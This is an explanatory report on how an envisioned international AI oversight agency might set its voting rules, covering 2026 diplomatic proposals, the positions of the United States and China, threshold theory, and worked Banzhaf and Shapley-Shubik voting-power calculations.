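# Voting rules and decision-making power in a proposed international AI agency

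## What an AI agency would decide and who wants a say

An international AI agency is a proposed organization through which governments would jointly oversee the most capable artificial intelligence systems and the companies that build them. Its advocates often model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. No such AI agency exists, and the governments that favor one have named some of its purposes but have not yet said how it would make decisions.

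If states create an international AI agency, they will have to write voting rules: who votes, how much each vote counts, how many votes a proposal needs to pass, who can block it, and whether a state that loses the vote must comply. The United States and China have the largest stake in these rules. Together they have most of the world's compute (the computing capacity, mostly specialized chips, used to train and run AI systems) and most of the leading developers. They are, for now, the "AI powers", and neither has endorsed the main proposal for an agency.

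### The September 2026 declaration

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched that proposal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on September 21, 2026, as world leaders met in New York for the UN General Assembly. The signatories want companies to test frontier models (the most advanced at a given time) before release and to let independent evaluators examine them. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification (checks that states and companies do what they have promised) and convene states when AI systems reach certain levels of capability.

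The declaration's cautious wording refers only to exploring an institution that would convene states, and such an institution might not have the power to order them to do anything. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the statement is not binding and leaves the capability levels undefined. The signatories also do not ask anyone to stop or slow research, according to DCNews, a Romanian outlet that relayed Politico's reporting. The declaration contains nothing on membership, organs or votes.

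Some press reports give the number of signatory states as 22. The original list has 22 names but only 20 states, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission, and the statement remains open to others. The signatories include Germany and the Netherlands but also countries outside Europe, such as Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Britain, France and the two AI powers did not sign. The signatories could found an agency among themselves and give it any voting rule they liked, but its inspectors would have no right to enter the data centers that matter most.

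Støre compared the future institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb told Politico that he too would prefer an IAEA-like body within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN label. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 would take up the proposal. The choice of forum affects the voting rules. A negotiation open to all UN members would involve more than 190 states and start from the custom of one vote per state. The G7 and G20 are small groups of large economies that decide by general agreement, without voting.

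### Where the United States and China stand

The US government rejects the idea. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told an audience in India in February 2026 that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (The Telegraph India, *We reject global AI governance*). President Trump repeated the point before the General Assembly on September 22. The next day Kratsios addressed the Security Council at a meeting France had convened. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Kratsios accepted international dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance", and according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* he dismissed the idea of a "global regulator". His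 objection covers any body whose votes could bind American companies, whatever majority those votes required.

Washington has built alternatives that involve no such vote. At home it relies on a voluntary accord with AI companies. Officials met the signatories on December 3, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they set: each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and aims to have a board committee review its compliance by the end of January 2027. Abroad, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains on November 15. The partners named in Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) include Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, all of which had signed the Finnish-Norwegian text. These states want both an agency and a secure place in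 the American supply chain, which may limit how hard they press Washington over the agency.

China is more receptive. It is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), and it called for shared global governance at the Security Council, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). However, support in principle commits a government to little, and it does not show which voting rule China would accept once a draft treaty gave foreign inspectors a right to enter Chinese data centers.

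Meanwhile the two powers have begun to talk to each other about AI. After Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, the White House announced a bilateral channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). It also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump's preferred name for AI is "super intelligence"), which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later gave the dialogue's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and letting each side alert the other to serious incidents.

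Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days before, the US Commerce Department had tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing had objected. Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails, the two of us", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Bessent also spoke of an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. During the same trip, Trump restated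 his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation".

An arrangement between two states needs no voting rule, because nothing happens unless both agree. Each AI power therefore has a complete veto in the bilateral dialogue, and an agency would have to offer both powers something in return for giving up any part of it. The dialogue could still help create an agency if the two powers agreed on limits first and then wanted other states to join, but it could also make an agency seem unnecessary to them.

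On November 9 French President Emmanuel Macron won support from states and companies for a Paris Call for AI safety. Developers that signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, promised mechanisms to shut down their models, but the French group CeSIA complained that the text lacks means of enforcement, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Later that month, at a summit in Barbados, Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had backed the call, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He also argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the call's principles. If governments acted on that suggestion, they could put pressure on companies whose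 home state stays outside an agency.

At the same summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk within a year, with "independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the request.

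### The organs that would vote

Most international organizations divide their work among three organs, and an AI agency would probably do the same. Every member state sits in the plenary, which typically meets about once a year. A smaller council of selected members makes decisions between those meetings. The secretariat is the permanent staff, led by a director-general. At the IAEA, the plenary is the General Conference and the council is the 35-member Board of Governors.

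In a hypothetical case, inspectors from the secretariat find a large data center that a member state never declared. The director-general asks the state to explain, finds the answer unsatisfactory and reports to the council. The council votes on whether the state has broken its obligations and, if so, what it must do. If the state still refuses, the plenary might vote to suspend its rights as a member. The council holds most of the contested votes in such a case, so who sits on it can matter as much as how many votes a proposal needs.

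### The basic terms of voting

A proposal's threshold is the number or share of votes it needs to pass. A simple majority is more than half the votes. A supermajority is any higher threshold, such as two-thirds or 85%. A quorum is the number of members who must attend for a vote to be valid.

A voting threshold means little until the drafters say what it is a share of. Suppose an agency has 100 members and a quorum of 51. Sixty members attend a meeting, where 20 abstain and 40 vote yes or no.

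- If the treaty requires a simple majority of members present and voting, 21 votes carry the proposal, about a fifth of the membership.
- If it requires two-thirds of members present and voting, 27 votes carry it.
- If it requires a majority of all members, the proposal needs 51 votes and fails even if all 40 vote yes.

Under the last of these rules, abstaining or being absent hurts a proposal as much as voting against it. This may suit a government that dislikes a measure but does not want to oppose it publicly.

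Unanimity requires every member to vote in favor. Consensus means members adopt a decision without a vote if none formally objects. One state can block any decision under either rule, but consensus lets a reluctant state stay silent and let a decision pass without endorsing it.

A veto is the power of one member to stop a decision alone. Some treaties grant it to named members, as the UN Charter does for the five permanent members of the Security Council. A veto can also result from weighted voting, in which members cast different numbers of votes according to some measure, such as the money they pay in. Whether a draft gives a member a veto in this way depends on both the member's share of the votes and the threshold for passing a decision. A member with 20% of the votes can block any decision that needs 85%, because the others have only 80% between them, but it can't block a decision alone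 if the threshold is a simple majority.

### What the members would vote on

The signatories of the September declaration mention standards and verification. Some proposals go much further and include limits on compute and orders to stop work. A treaty would have to give the agency those powers explicitly. The table lists decisions roughly from routine to grave, except that admission and amendment come last because they change the agency itself.

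| Decision | What members would settle | If the proposal fails |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | How much to spend and how to divide the bill | The old budget continues or the money runs out, depending on the treaty |
| Technical standards | How developers test models and what incidents they report | National rules and company practice remain |
| Compute limits | How much compute a developer may use to train a model | Any earlier limit stands; otherwise there is none |
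| Inspections | Whether inspectors visit a particular site | The agency relies on what the state has declared |
| Findings of non-compliance | Whether a state has broken its obligations | The state keeps its good standing |
| Orders to halt work | Whether a developer must stop a training run or withdraw a model | The work goes on |
| Admission of members | Whether an applicant may join | The applicant stays outside the rules |
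| Amendment of the treaty | Whether to change the agency's powers or its voting rules | The old text stays |

The right-hand column gives one reason why the agency need not use the same voting rule for every decision. If members fail to amend the treaty this year, they can usually try again next year with little harm done, but if they fail to halt a dangerous training run, it may finish before they meet again. The budget needs a new decision every year or two, so a state that can block it gains leverage over all the agency's other activities, including inspections that the state would rather avoid.

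The decisions also differ in whom they affect and how easily they can be reversed. All members pay toward the budget, but an order to halt work affects one company and its government. Members can revise a flawed test standard at their next meeting, but a company that has abandoned a training run may have lost months to a rival, and a state cannot take back what inspectors saw at its site. Existing organizations vary their voting rules on such grounds. The IAEA's Board takes most decisions by a simple majority of members present and voting but needs a two-thirds majority to set the amount of the budget. An amendment to the IAEA's statute must be approved by two-thirds of the General Conference and then accepted by two-thirds of all members.

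### What each group could lose

A bad voting rule could give other states control over the AI powers' own industries. With one vote for each state and a simple majority, governments that have no leading developer could stop American or Chinese training runs, and either power could gather votes to hold back the other. Other advanced states, such as those that make chips or have smaller AI companies, have more to fear from a rule that lets Washington and Beijing settle everything between them, because the two could set limits that preserve their lead and expect everyone else to comply. Developing states could be shut out of the technology by compute limits on which they had no real say, while still suffering the accidents and attacks that the agency failed to prevent. Guterres had this in mind in February when he warned that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries". Deadlock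 would also hurt these groups unequally, because developers carry on as before when an agency cannot decide, and most of the leading developers are in the United States and China.

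## How strict should a voting rule be?

A state that agrees to decide by vote may be outvoted and have to live with decisions that harm it. It also has to spend time and make concessions to win other members' agreement. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, weighs these drawbacks against each other for individuals choosing the rules of their own government. Scholars of international organizations have since applied the argument to states.

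### The trade-off behind a threshold

If any single member can commit the whole group, each member expects to suffer a great deal from the others' decisions. As the threshold rises, fewer proposals that a member dislikes will pass, and under unanimity it can block anything that harms it. But a higher threshold also makes agreement harder to reach. Bargaining is fairly easy at low thresholds because if one member asks too much for its vote, the others can turn to someone else. Near unanimity they have nobody else to turn to, so each member has reason to hold out for a larger share. Buchanan and Tullock thought that in a group of substantial size the burden of bargaining, including the loss from agreements never reached, might approach infinity. The best threshold minimizes the sum of this burden and the harm a member expects from the others' decisions.

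Simple majority isn't special in this argument, because the lowest total could fall at any threshold, and at a different one for each type of decision. A member will want a rule close to unanimity for decisions that could take away something it already has, and it may prefer no collective decision at all to a looser rule. Buchanan and Tullock also expected people to accept lower thresholds for general laws than for measures that single someone out. By that reasoning, a compute limit on every developer could pass with a smaller majority than an order to stop one company's training run.

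The best voting threshold depends on how much a proposal's supporters gain and its opponents lose. Suppose a council has 12 members. State A has 75% of the world's compute, B has 15%, and the other ten have 1% each, but for now each member has one vote. A proposal brings each supporter a gain G and each opponent a loss L. With k supporters, the members as a group do at least as well by passing it if k × G is at least (12 − k) × L. This is true when supporters make up at least L / (L + G) of the members. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) derives an equivalent formula for states that do not yet know which side of future votes they will be on.

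Urgency lowers the best threshold. If every member suffers a harm D when the proposal fails, supporters gain G + D when it passes and opponents lose only L − D. The best threshold is then (L − D) / (L + G).

| Situation | Loss to each opponent (L) | Gain to each supporter (G) | Harm to everyone if it fails (D) | Best threshold | Votes out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 6 |
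| Opponents lose twice as much | 2 | 1 | 0 | 67% | 8 |
| Opponents lose five times as much | 5 | 1 | 0 | 83% | 10 |
| The same, but delay hurts everyone | 5 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 6 |

If the vote splits six to six, gains and losses balance exactly. A council would still require seven votes, so that two halves of the membership could not pass opposite decisions.

The formula gives the same share for 12 members as for 190, but it leaves out bargaining, which depends heavily on the number of members. Suppose each member independently has a 95% chance of accepting a reasonable proposal. All 12 members of the example council would accept it 54% of the time. All members of a 35-member body, the size of the IAEA's Board, would accept it about 17% of the time, and all members of a 190-member body would accept about one proposal in 17,000. With a two-thirds threshold, nearly every such proposal would pass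 at all three sizes. Real states follow their allies and trade concessions, so unanimity is more common than under this assumption, but a larger membership still has more potential holdouts.

### When the losers can refuse

The discussion so far has assumed that states comply when they lose a vote. Governments can refuse, and Maggi and Morelli asked which voting rules states would still follow if nobody could force them to. In their basic model, a joint action works only if every member takes part. Members vote, and each then decides whether to act. A state that lost the vote compares its loss from complying now with the value of the future cooperation it would forfeit by refusing.

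In the paper's two-country example, joint action is worth 1 to each country and costs a supporter 0.5 and an opponent 1.2. If the two disagree and act anyway, the supporter gains 0.5 and the opponent loses 0.2, so acting is best for the pair. The opponent will go along only if it expects to recover its 0.2 later. Suppose each country is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, the two act whenever at least one is in favor, and a refusal ends cooperation for good. Each then gains 0.2 per round on average, and the opponent complies if it values the next round's gains at least half as much as this round's.

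When member states are patient enough, the best rule is typically a majority of some size. When they are less patient, the best rule they will keep to is unanimity, because it never requires a state to act against its own interest. Maggi and Morelli found that majority rule is easier to sustain where governments are stable, the organization makes decisions often, members tend to want the same things, or winners can compensate losers. At intermediate levels of patience, an organization does best with unanimity for high-stakes issues and a majority for the rest. *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (Caro-Burnett, 2020) extended this work to unequal votes and showed that the best self-enforcing arrangement in its model amounts to a set of voting weights.

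The law professors Eric Posner and Alan Sykes also expected states that are alike and patient to accept lower thresholds, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). They thought this would favor organizations made up only of rich states. The two AI powers are unlikely candidates for a lower threshold despite their wealth, because they compete in the technology the agency would oversee. A government that expects a lead in AI to be decisive has little reason to give it up for later cooperation.

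In *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (2014), Posner and Sykes argued that no major voting system both allows efficient decisions and protects members' legitimate interests. A normal vote counts supporters and opponents without measuring how much each stands to gain or lose. They proposed quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a price that rises with the square of the number bought, but conceded that it may be too unusual to be adopted soon.

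States that accept the risk of being outvoted often want a way to leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found that organizations created between 1945 and 2014 were more likely to have exit clauses if members decided by majority or weighted vote than if they decided unanimously. They concluded that weaker states treat a right to leave as insurance against later policy changes.

### Choosing a rule as part of a larger design

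Voting is one of several things that states settle when they found an organization. In 2001 Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, proposed that states shape institutions deliberately to solve particular problems. They compared institutions on five features:

- membership, meaning who may join;
- scope, or which issues the institution covers;
- centralization, or which tasks a central body carries out, such as collecting information or judging disputes;
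- control, which includes voting rules;
- flexibility, or how members adjust the arrangement when circumstances change.

They expected these features to depend on how sharply states disagree over how to divide the gains, how tempting it is to cheat, how many states the issue involves and how unequal those states are. They also expected uncertainty to matter, whether about what other states are doing, what they want, or what an action will lead to.

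Three of their conjectures concern control. Each state has less control as membership grows, because many vetoes would paralyze the organization. Control becomes more unequal when contributions are unequal, since a state whose money or participation is vital can demand more say. When consequences are hard to foresee, states want more power to block decisions, because they fear being bound to something that turns out badly.

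An AI agency would meet all three conditions at once. A membership of 100 or more states would be a reason for majority voting. The concentration of compute would give the United States and China grounds to demand extra votes or seats, and uncertainty about what future AI systems can do would make nearly every government want a veto. Koremenos and colleagues considered each condition with the others held constant, so a drafter cannot use their conjectures to decide which condition should prevail.

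Flexibility can partly replace a strict threshold. An escape clause, for example, lets a state opt out of a decision without blocking it for others. Koremenos and colleagues also cite the Antarctic Treaty, which required unanimous consent for changes during its first thirty years. After that, individual states could press for renegotiation under majority rule. An AI agency could likewise start with high thresholds and lower them once members had seen how it used its powers. The treaty would have to set the date for lowering them in advance, because otherwise the states with vetoes would have to agree to give them up.

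### What the evidence shows

Blake and Payton (2015) tested some of these expectations on 334 organizations founded between 1944 and 2005. For 266 of them, they found the original rule by which the highest organ, usually the plenary, made ordinary decisions. According to Forethought's summary, around 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. Blake and Payton then used a regression to estimate how the choice of rule varied with an organization's size, subject and founders.

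Organizations with more founders were less likely to require unanimity. For an organization with no major power among its founders and no security or economic purpose, the estimated chance of a unanimity rule was about 50% with five founders, 25% with 15 and close to zero with more than 40. A security purpose raised the chance of unanimity by 48 percentage points. Banks and funds were 76 points more likely to use weighted voting, and organizations with a major power among their founders were 8 points more likely to use it.

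An AI agency would probably have many members, which these estimates associate with majority voting, and a security purpose, which they associate with unanimity. If it is to cover most of the world's compute, it would probably also include at least one major power, which they associate with weighted votes. A drafter cannot add these effects together, because Blake and Payton calculated the 48-point figure for an organization of average size, with about 15 founders. Their data also leave out smaller councils, where an AI agency would probably hold most of its contested votes. Most importantly, the study shows which rules states chose but does not measure how well those rules worked.

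In a survey by Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022), people who work at international organizations rated problem-solving lower where members decide by consensus and higher where the secretariat has autonomy. This summary of the results comes from a rough note by Forethought that draws partly on conversations with language models. The survey measured opinions, and it can't isolate the effect of the voting rule. States may insist on consensus where they disagree most, and organizations with such members might solve fewer problems under any rule. A stronger test would follow organizations that changed their voting rule while their members and tasks stayed much the same.

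A voting rule has to provide legitimacy as well as speed. Gould (2016), who coded the decision rules of 219 organizations, quotes Jones's warning that moving the World Trade Organization (WTO) away from consensus might make it more efficient but could endanger "one of the WTO's greatest assets: its legitimacy."

### Power and historical accident

Some scholars doubt that efficiency explains much about how states organize their cooperation. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, called rational-design explanations "weak and incomplete" for the informal bodies he studied. The history of formal organizations raises similar doubts. Japan and Germany still have no permanent seat on the UN Security Council because of a decision made in 1944–45. Forethought notes that under the EU's Treaty of Nice, governments bargained over how many votes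 each would have instead of using an objective measure.

Koremenos and colleagues also use the Security Council example, but they draw a different lesson from it. They argue that states have every reason to fight over rules at the start because rules are hard to change. Later changes also involve deliberate choices. For example, the countries that generate most patents moved intellectual property from the World Intellectual Property Organization to the WTO because the WTO had better means of enforcement. Koremenos and colleagues do not claim to explain everything, and they accept that governments make mistakes.

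This reply shows that states act with purpose, but that purpose may be to gain an advantage for themselves. If any rule that favors a powerful state counts as a fair return for its participation, almost no rule could count as evidence against the theory. Buchanan and Tullock themselves applied their argument more narrowly. They assumed that people choosing a rule could not predict which side they would be on, and they thought their analysis had little relevance where one lasting coalition already held a clear advantage. But the AI powers know that most orders to halt work would fall on their own companies. A designer can still use the trade-off to estimate the burden each rule would place on members, but should not expect Washington or Beijing to accept a rule merely because it is best on average.

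### A budget and an order to halt a training run

In theory, the threshold for passing a budget should be fairly low. A member that loses the vote pays somewhat more than it wanted, and it may win next time. If opponents lose about as much as supporters gain, and having no budget does any harm, the best threshold is below 50%, so a simple majority is enough. Members that fund most of the budget have more to lose, and a two-thirds rule like the IAEA's gives them some protection.

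The theory gives no such clear answer for an order to halt a training run. Suppose each opponent in the example council would lose 20 from such an order, because its own developers would have to stop similar work, and each supporter would gain 1. If the run poses no danger, the best threshold is 20/21, or 95%, which means all 12 votes. But suppose the run could cause a disaster in which every member would lose 100. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the expected harm to each member is 1 and the best threshold is 11 votes. If the chance is 10%, the expected harm is 10 and six votes are enough. Members that disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about the rule, and they have to write it into the treaty before they know what kind of run it will apply to.

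A lower threshold also does nothing to make A obey an order to halt. Even at a 10% risk, A gives up 20 by halting and avoids an expected harm of only 10. It will comply only if it expects future cooperation to be worth at least the difference of 10, and a state with 75% of the world's compute may think it can do without the others. Unanimity would avoid this problem because A could veto any order it opposed, but A could then continue the run and leave the other 11 members exposed to the danger.

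Drafters can reduce this conflict by replacing the permanent stop order with a temporary pause, instead of changing the voting threshold. Suppose each opponent loses 2 from a pause of a few weeks, and the pause gives inspectors enough time to find and remove the danger. At a 1% risk, the best threshold drops from 11 votes to 4, so a simple majority is more than enough. A would lose 1 on balance by complying, compared with 19 if it had to stop permanently.

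## How to calculate who controls a vote

From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union, and that vote could never change a result. A proposal needed 12 votes, and every other member had an even number of them, as the blog post *Voting power* explains. The others could reach 10 votes or 12 but never 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have mattered. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) call a member in this position a dummy in *A Priori Voting Power*.

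A government that looks only at its share of the votes in a draft treaty could miss a flaw like this. Voting power is how often a member's vote can change the result, and it depends on both the threshold and the number of votes each member has. For a small council, anyone can calculate it with a spreadsheet.

### A council of three

Suppose a council has three members, P with 50 votes, Q with 49 and R with 1, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. A winning coalition is any group of members, allied or not, whose votes together reach the threshold. The winning coalitions here are P with Q, P with R, and all three together. A member is critical if switching its vote alone would change the result. The table lists all eight ways the members can vote.

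| P (50) | Q (49) | R (1) | Votes in favor | Result | Critical members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 | Passes | P |
| Yes | Yes | No | 99 | Passes | P, Q |
| Yes | No | Yes | 51 | Passes | P, R |
| Yes | No | No | 50 | Fails | Q, R |
| No | Yes | Yes | 50 | Fails | P |
| No | Yes | No | 49 | Fails | P |
| No | No | Yes | 1 | Fails | P |
| No | No | No | 0 | Fails | None |

The Banzhaf measure, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, is the share of these patterns in which a member is critical. P is critical in six of the eight (75%), and Q and R are critical in two each (25%). Q has 49 times as many votes as R but no more power, because either can form a majority with P, and the two together cannot reach 51 votes without P.

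A shorter method gives the same answer. For each member, count the winning coalitions that would lose if that member left, then divide by 2^(n − 1), where n is the number of members. P is critical to all three winning coalitions, so its score is 3/4. Q and R are each critical to one, so each scores 1/4.

Small changes to the threshold can have large effects. If this council required 52 votes, P and R together would fall one short. R would become a dummy, and P and Q would each be critical in half the patterns.

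The Shapley-Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954, is the share of the possible orders of joining a coalition in which a member is pivotal. The pivotal member is the one whose votes bring the total up to the threshold. Three members can join in six orders. P is pivotal in four of them, and Q and R in one each, so the index is 67% for P and 17% each for Q and R. With n members, there are n! orders. For each losing group of s others that a member would turn into a winning one, that member is pivotal in s! × (n − s − 1)! orders. Its index is the sum of these counts over all such groups, divided by n!.

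*Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman, 1968) also examined how easily the organization as a whole can make a decision. A body's power to act is the number of winning coalitions divided by the number of possible coalitions, including the empty one. For P, Q and R, it is 3/8, or 37.5%.

### Twelve members with equal votes

Each of the 12 members of the example council can vote yes or no, so there are 2^12, or 4,096, possible voting patterns. If each member has one vote, A's results are the same as the smallest member's, even though A has 75% of the world's compute.

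| Votes needed | Patterns that pass | Body's power to act | Patterns in which a given member is critical | Member's power to block | Member's power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 | 1,586 | 38.7% | 22.6% | 29.1% | 18.4% |
| 8 of 12 | 794 | 19.4% | 16.1% | 41.6% | 10.0% |
| 10 of 12 | 79 | 1.9% | 2.7% | 69.6% | 1.4% |
| 12 of 12 | 1 | 0.02% | 0.05% | 100% | 0.02% |

The last two columns use Coleman's distinction between a member's power to prevent action and its power to initiate it. The power to block is the share of passing patterns in which the member could have defeated the proposal by switching to no. The power to initiate is the share of failing patterns in which it could have carried the proposal by switching to yes. When seven votes are needed, for example, A is critical in the 462 of 1,586 passing patterns where it and exactly six others vote yes, so its power to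 block is 29.1%.

A country with major AI companies that mainly fears orders against them will care most about its power to block decisions. This power rises with the voting threshold until unanimity gives the country a complete veto. A state that wants the agency to restrain developers elsewhere needs the power to initiate decisions, which almost disappears under unanimity. The Banzhaf measure combines the two powers, so a drafter should calculate them separately.

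Many published studies give each member's share of the total power instead of the measure itself. On the example council, that share is one-twelfth at every threshold in the table, and so is the Shapley-Shubik index. Shares are useful for comparing members under one rule, but they don't show how sharply every member's influence falls between a simple majority and unanimity. For this reason, Felsenthal and Machover warn against using shares to compare different rules.

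They also warn against adding members' scores. Under the 1958 rule, France and Germany each had a Banzhaf measure of 0.3125 and Belgium had 0.1875, a total of 0.8125. But if the three had agreed always to vote together, their measure as a bloc would have been 0.75. To find an alliance's power, a drafter has to treat it as one member with the combined votes and recalculate.

Admitting new members also changes how much power each member has. Felsenthal and Machover found that existing members usually lost power when the European Union or its predecessor admitted others. Luxembourg, however, gained power in 1973, 1981 and 1995, mostly because governments had allocated the votes badly. An AI agency that admits states in stages would need to repeat the calculation before each admission.

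The example council's voting patterns fit in a spreadsheet with 4,096 rows, but a plenary of 190 states has far too many patterns to list. Software can calculate voting power without listing them all. In *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, Petróczy (2026) used a Python package to calculate Banzhaf indices for the 191 members of the International Monetary Fund, whose votes depend mostly on their financial quotas.

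### Which measure to use

The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik measures often give similar results, but they rest on different ideas of power. The Banzhaf measure concerns influence over whether a proposal passes. Felsenthal and Machover interpret the Shapley-Shubik index as a member's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide. Coleman objected that most collective decisions have no such prize. A law or resolution has its own consequences, and the winners can't divide these as they like.

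His objection applies to most of what an AI agency would decide. An order to halt a dangerous training run protects states that voted against it as well as those that voted for it, and the halted company bears much of the cost. The Banzhaf measure is therefore the better guide to votes on compute limits, inspections and stop orders. The Shapley-Shubik index might suit a vote to share out something valuable, such as access to a jointly owned data center, if a majority could keep it for itself. Felsenthal and Machover doubt that even the idea of power behind that index can be made fully consistent.

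The choice of measure matters most when one member has many votes and a large number of others have few. In an example from Petróczy, one member has 20% of the votes, 100 members share the rest equally, and the threshold is 50%. The large member has 74% of the total power by the Banzhaf measure but only 25% by the Shapley-Shubik index. The Banzhaf figure is high because the small members' random votes nearly cancel out, which usually leaves the large member to decide. Petróczy cites research in which the economist Dennis Leech found that the Shapley-Shubik index tends to underestimate the largest member's influence in real bodies of this kind, such as companies with a few large shareholders. But the Banzhaf figure holds only while the small members vote independently. If all 100 voted together, they would have 80% of the votes and the large member would have no power.

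### What the calculations leave out

The Banzhaf and Coleman figures above are based on the assumption that each member votes yes or no at random, with equal probability and independently of the others, which no real council does. Diplomats usually negotiate a text until they expect it to succeed, so a power to act of 38.7% does not mean that 38.7% of proposals would pass. If each of the 12 members had a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, as in the earlier calculation, even unanimity would succeed 54% of the time. Coleman said that his analysis was no basis for predicting behavior, though it could contribute to a prediction.

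Most of the research also leaves out abstention. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, point out that scholars have therefore repeatedly misstated the UN Security Council's voting rule by treating a permanent member's abstention as a veto. Suppose each member of the example council is equally likely to vote yes, vote no or abstain, and there is no quorum. A proposal would pass in 43% of voting patterns if it needed a majority of members voting, but in only 7% if it needed a majority of all members. Real members would not abstain a third of the time, but a drafter who considers only yes and no votes would find no difference between the two rules.

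Alliances can change the results even more. With one vote each and a threshold of seven, A is critical in 22.6% of patterns. If the ten smaller members always voted together, they could pass anything, and neither A nor B would ever be critical. If instead five of them followed A and five followed B, each camp would have six votes and nothing could pass without both. Each AI power would then have a veto that isn't written in the treaty, as long as its allies stayed loyal. A power could secure that loyalty by offering chips, cloud access or military protection.

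The political scientists Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, argued that power indices either ignore what governments want or include it in ways that give unstable and misleading results. They also argued that the indices cannot account for the power to set the agenda. In an AI agency, a director-general with the sole power to bring findings of non-compliance to the council might have more influence over those findings than most voting members.

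The main defense is that states write a constitution before they know what disputes it will have to settle. Felsenthal and Machover compare equal voting power to equality before the law, which gives people the same formal rights without promising them the same success. They argue that judging a rule by itself requires setting aside current alliances and preferences, which may change while the rule remains. Leech's *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach* (2003) defends such analysis as a way to discover properties of voting systems that are not otherwise obvious. *The voting power approach*, a reply to the critic Max Albert, concedes that the theory of power indices makes no predictions that evidence could disprove, but argues that political scientists would be unwise to ignore the indices.

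Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, rejected the argument from uncertainty, replying that treating all future cases as equally likely makes the conclusions depend on how the analyst divides the future into cases. The example council has 4,096 equally likely patterns if its members act separately but only four if they form two camps, and the treaty does not specify which count is right.

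The defense, like Buchanan and Tullock's argument, is weaker for an AI agency because its founders could already predict some of the disputes. A drafter should therefore calculate each rule at least twice, once with independent members and once with the most plausible blocs. The first calculation can reveal mistakes such as Luxembourg's useless vote, and the second shows whether a rule that looks balanced would give control to an existing alliance.

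### Weighting states by population

In 1946, almost 20 years before Banzhaf, the British psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose worked out what people now call the Banzhaf measure. According to Felsenthal and Machover, the founding of the United Nations led him to ask how much power each nation should have in a world assembly if citizens everywhere were to have equal influence. He assumed that each nation's representative would vote as the majority at home wished.

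A voter in a larger country is less likely to decide a national vote. If people vote at random, that probability falls with the square root of the number of voters. It is about one in 1,250 in a country with a million voters and one in 12,500 in a country with 100 million. To make up for this, Penrose argued that each country's voting power in the assembly should be proportional to the square root of its number of voters. The larger country would then have ten times the power of the smaller one, although it has 100 times as many voters.

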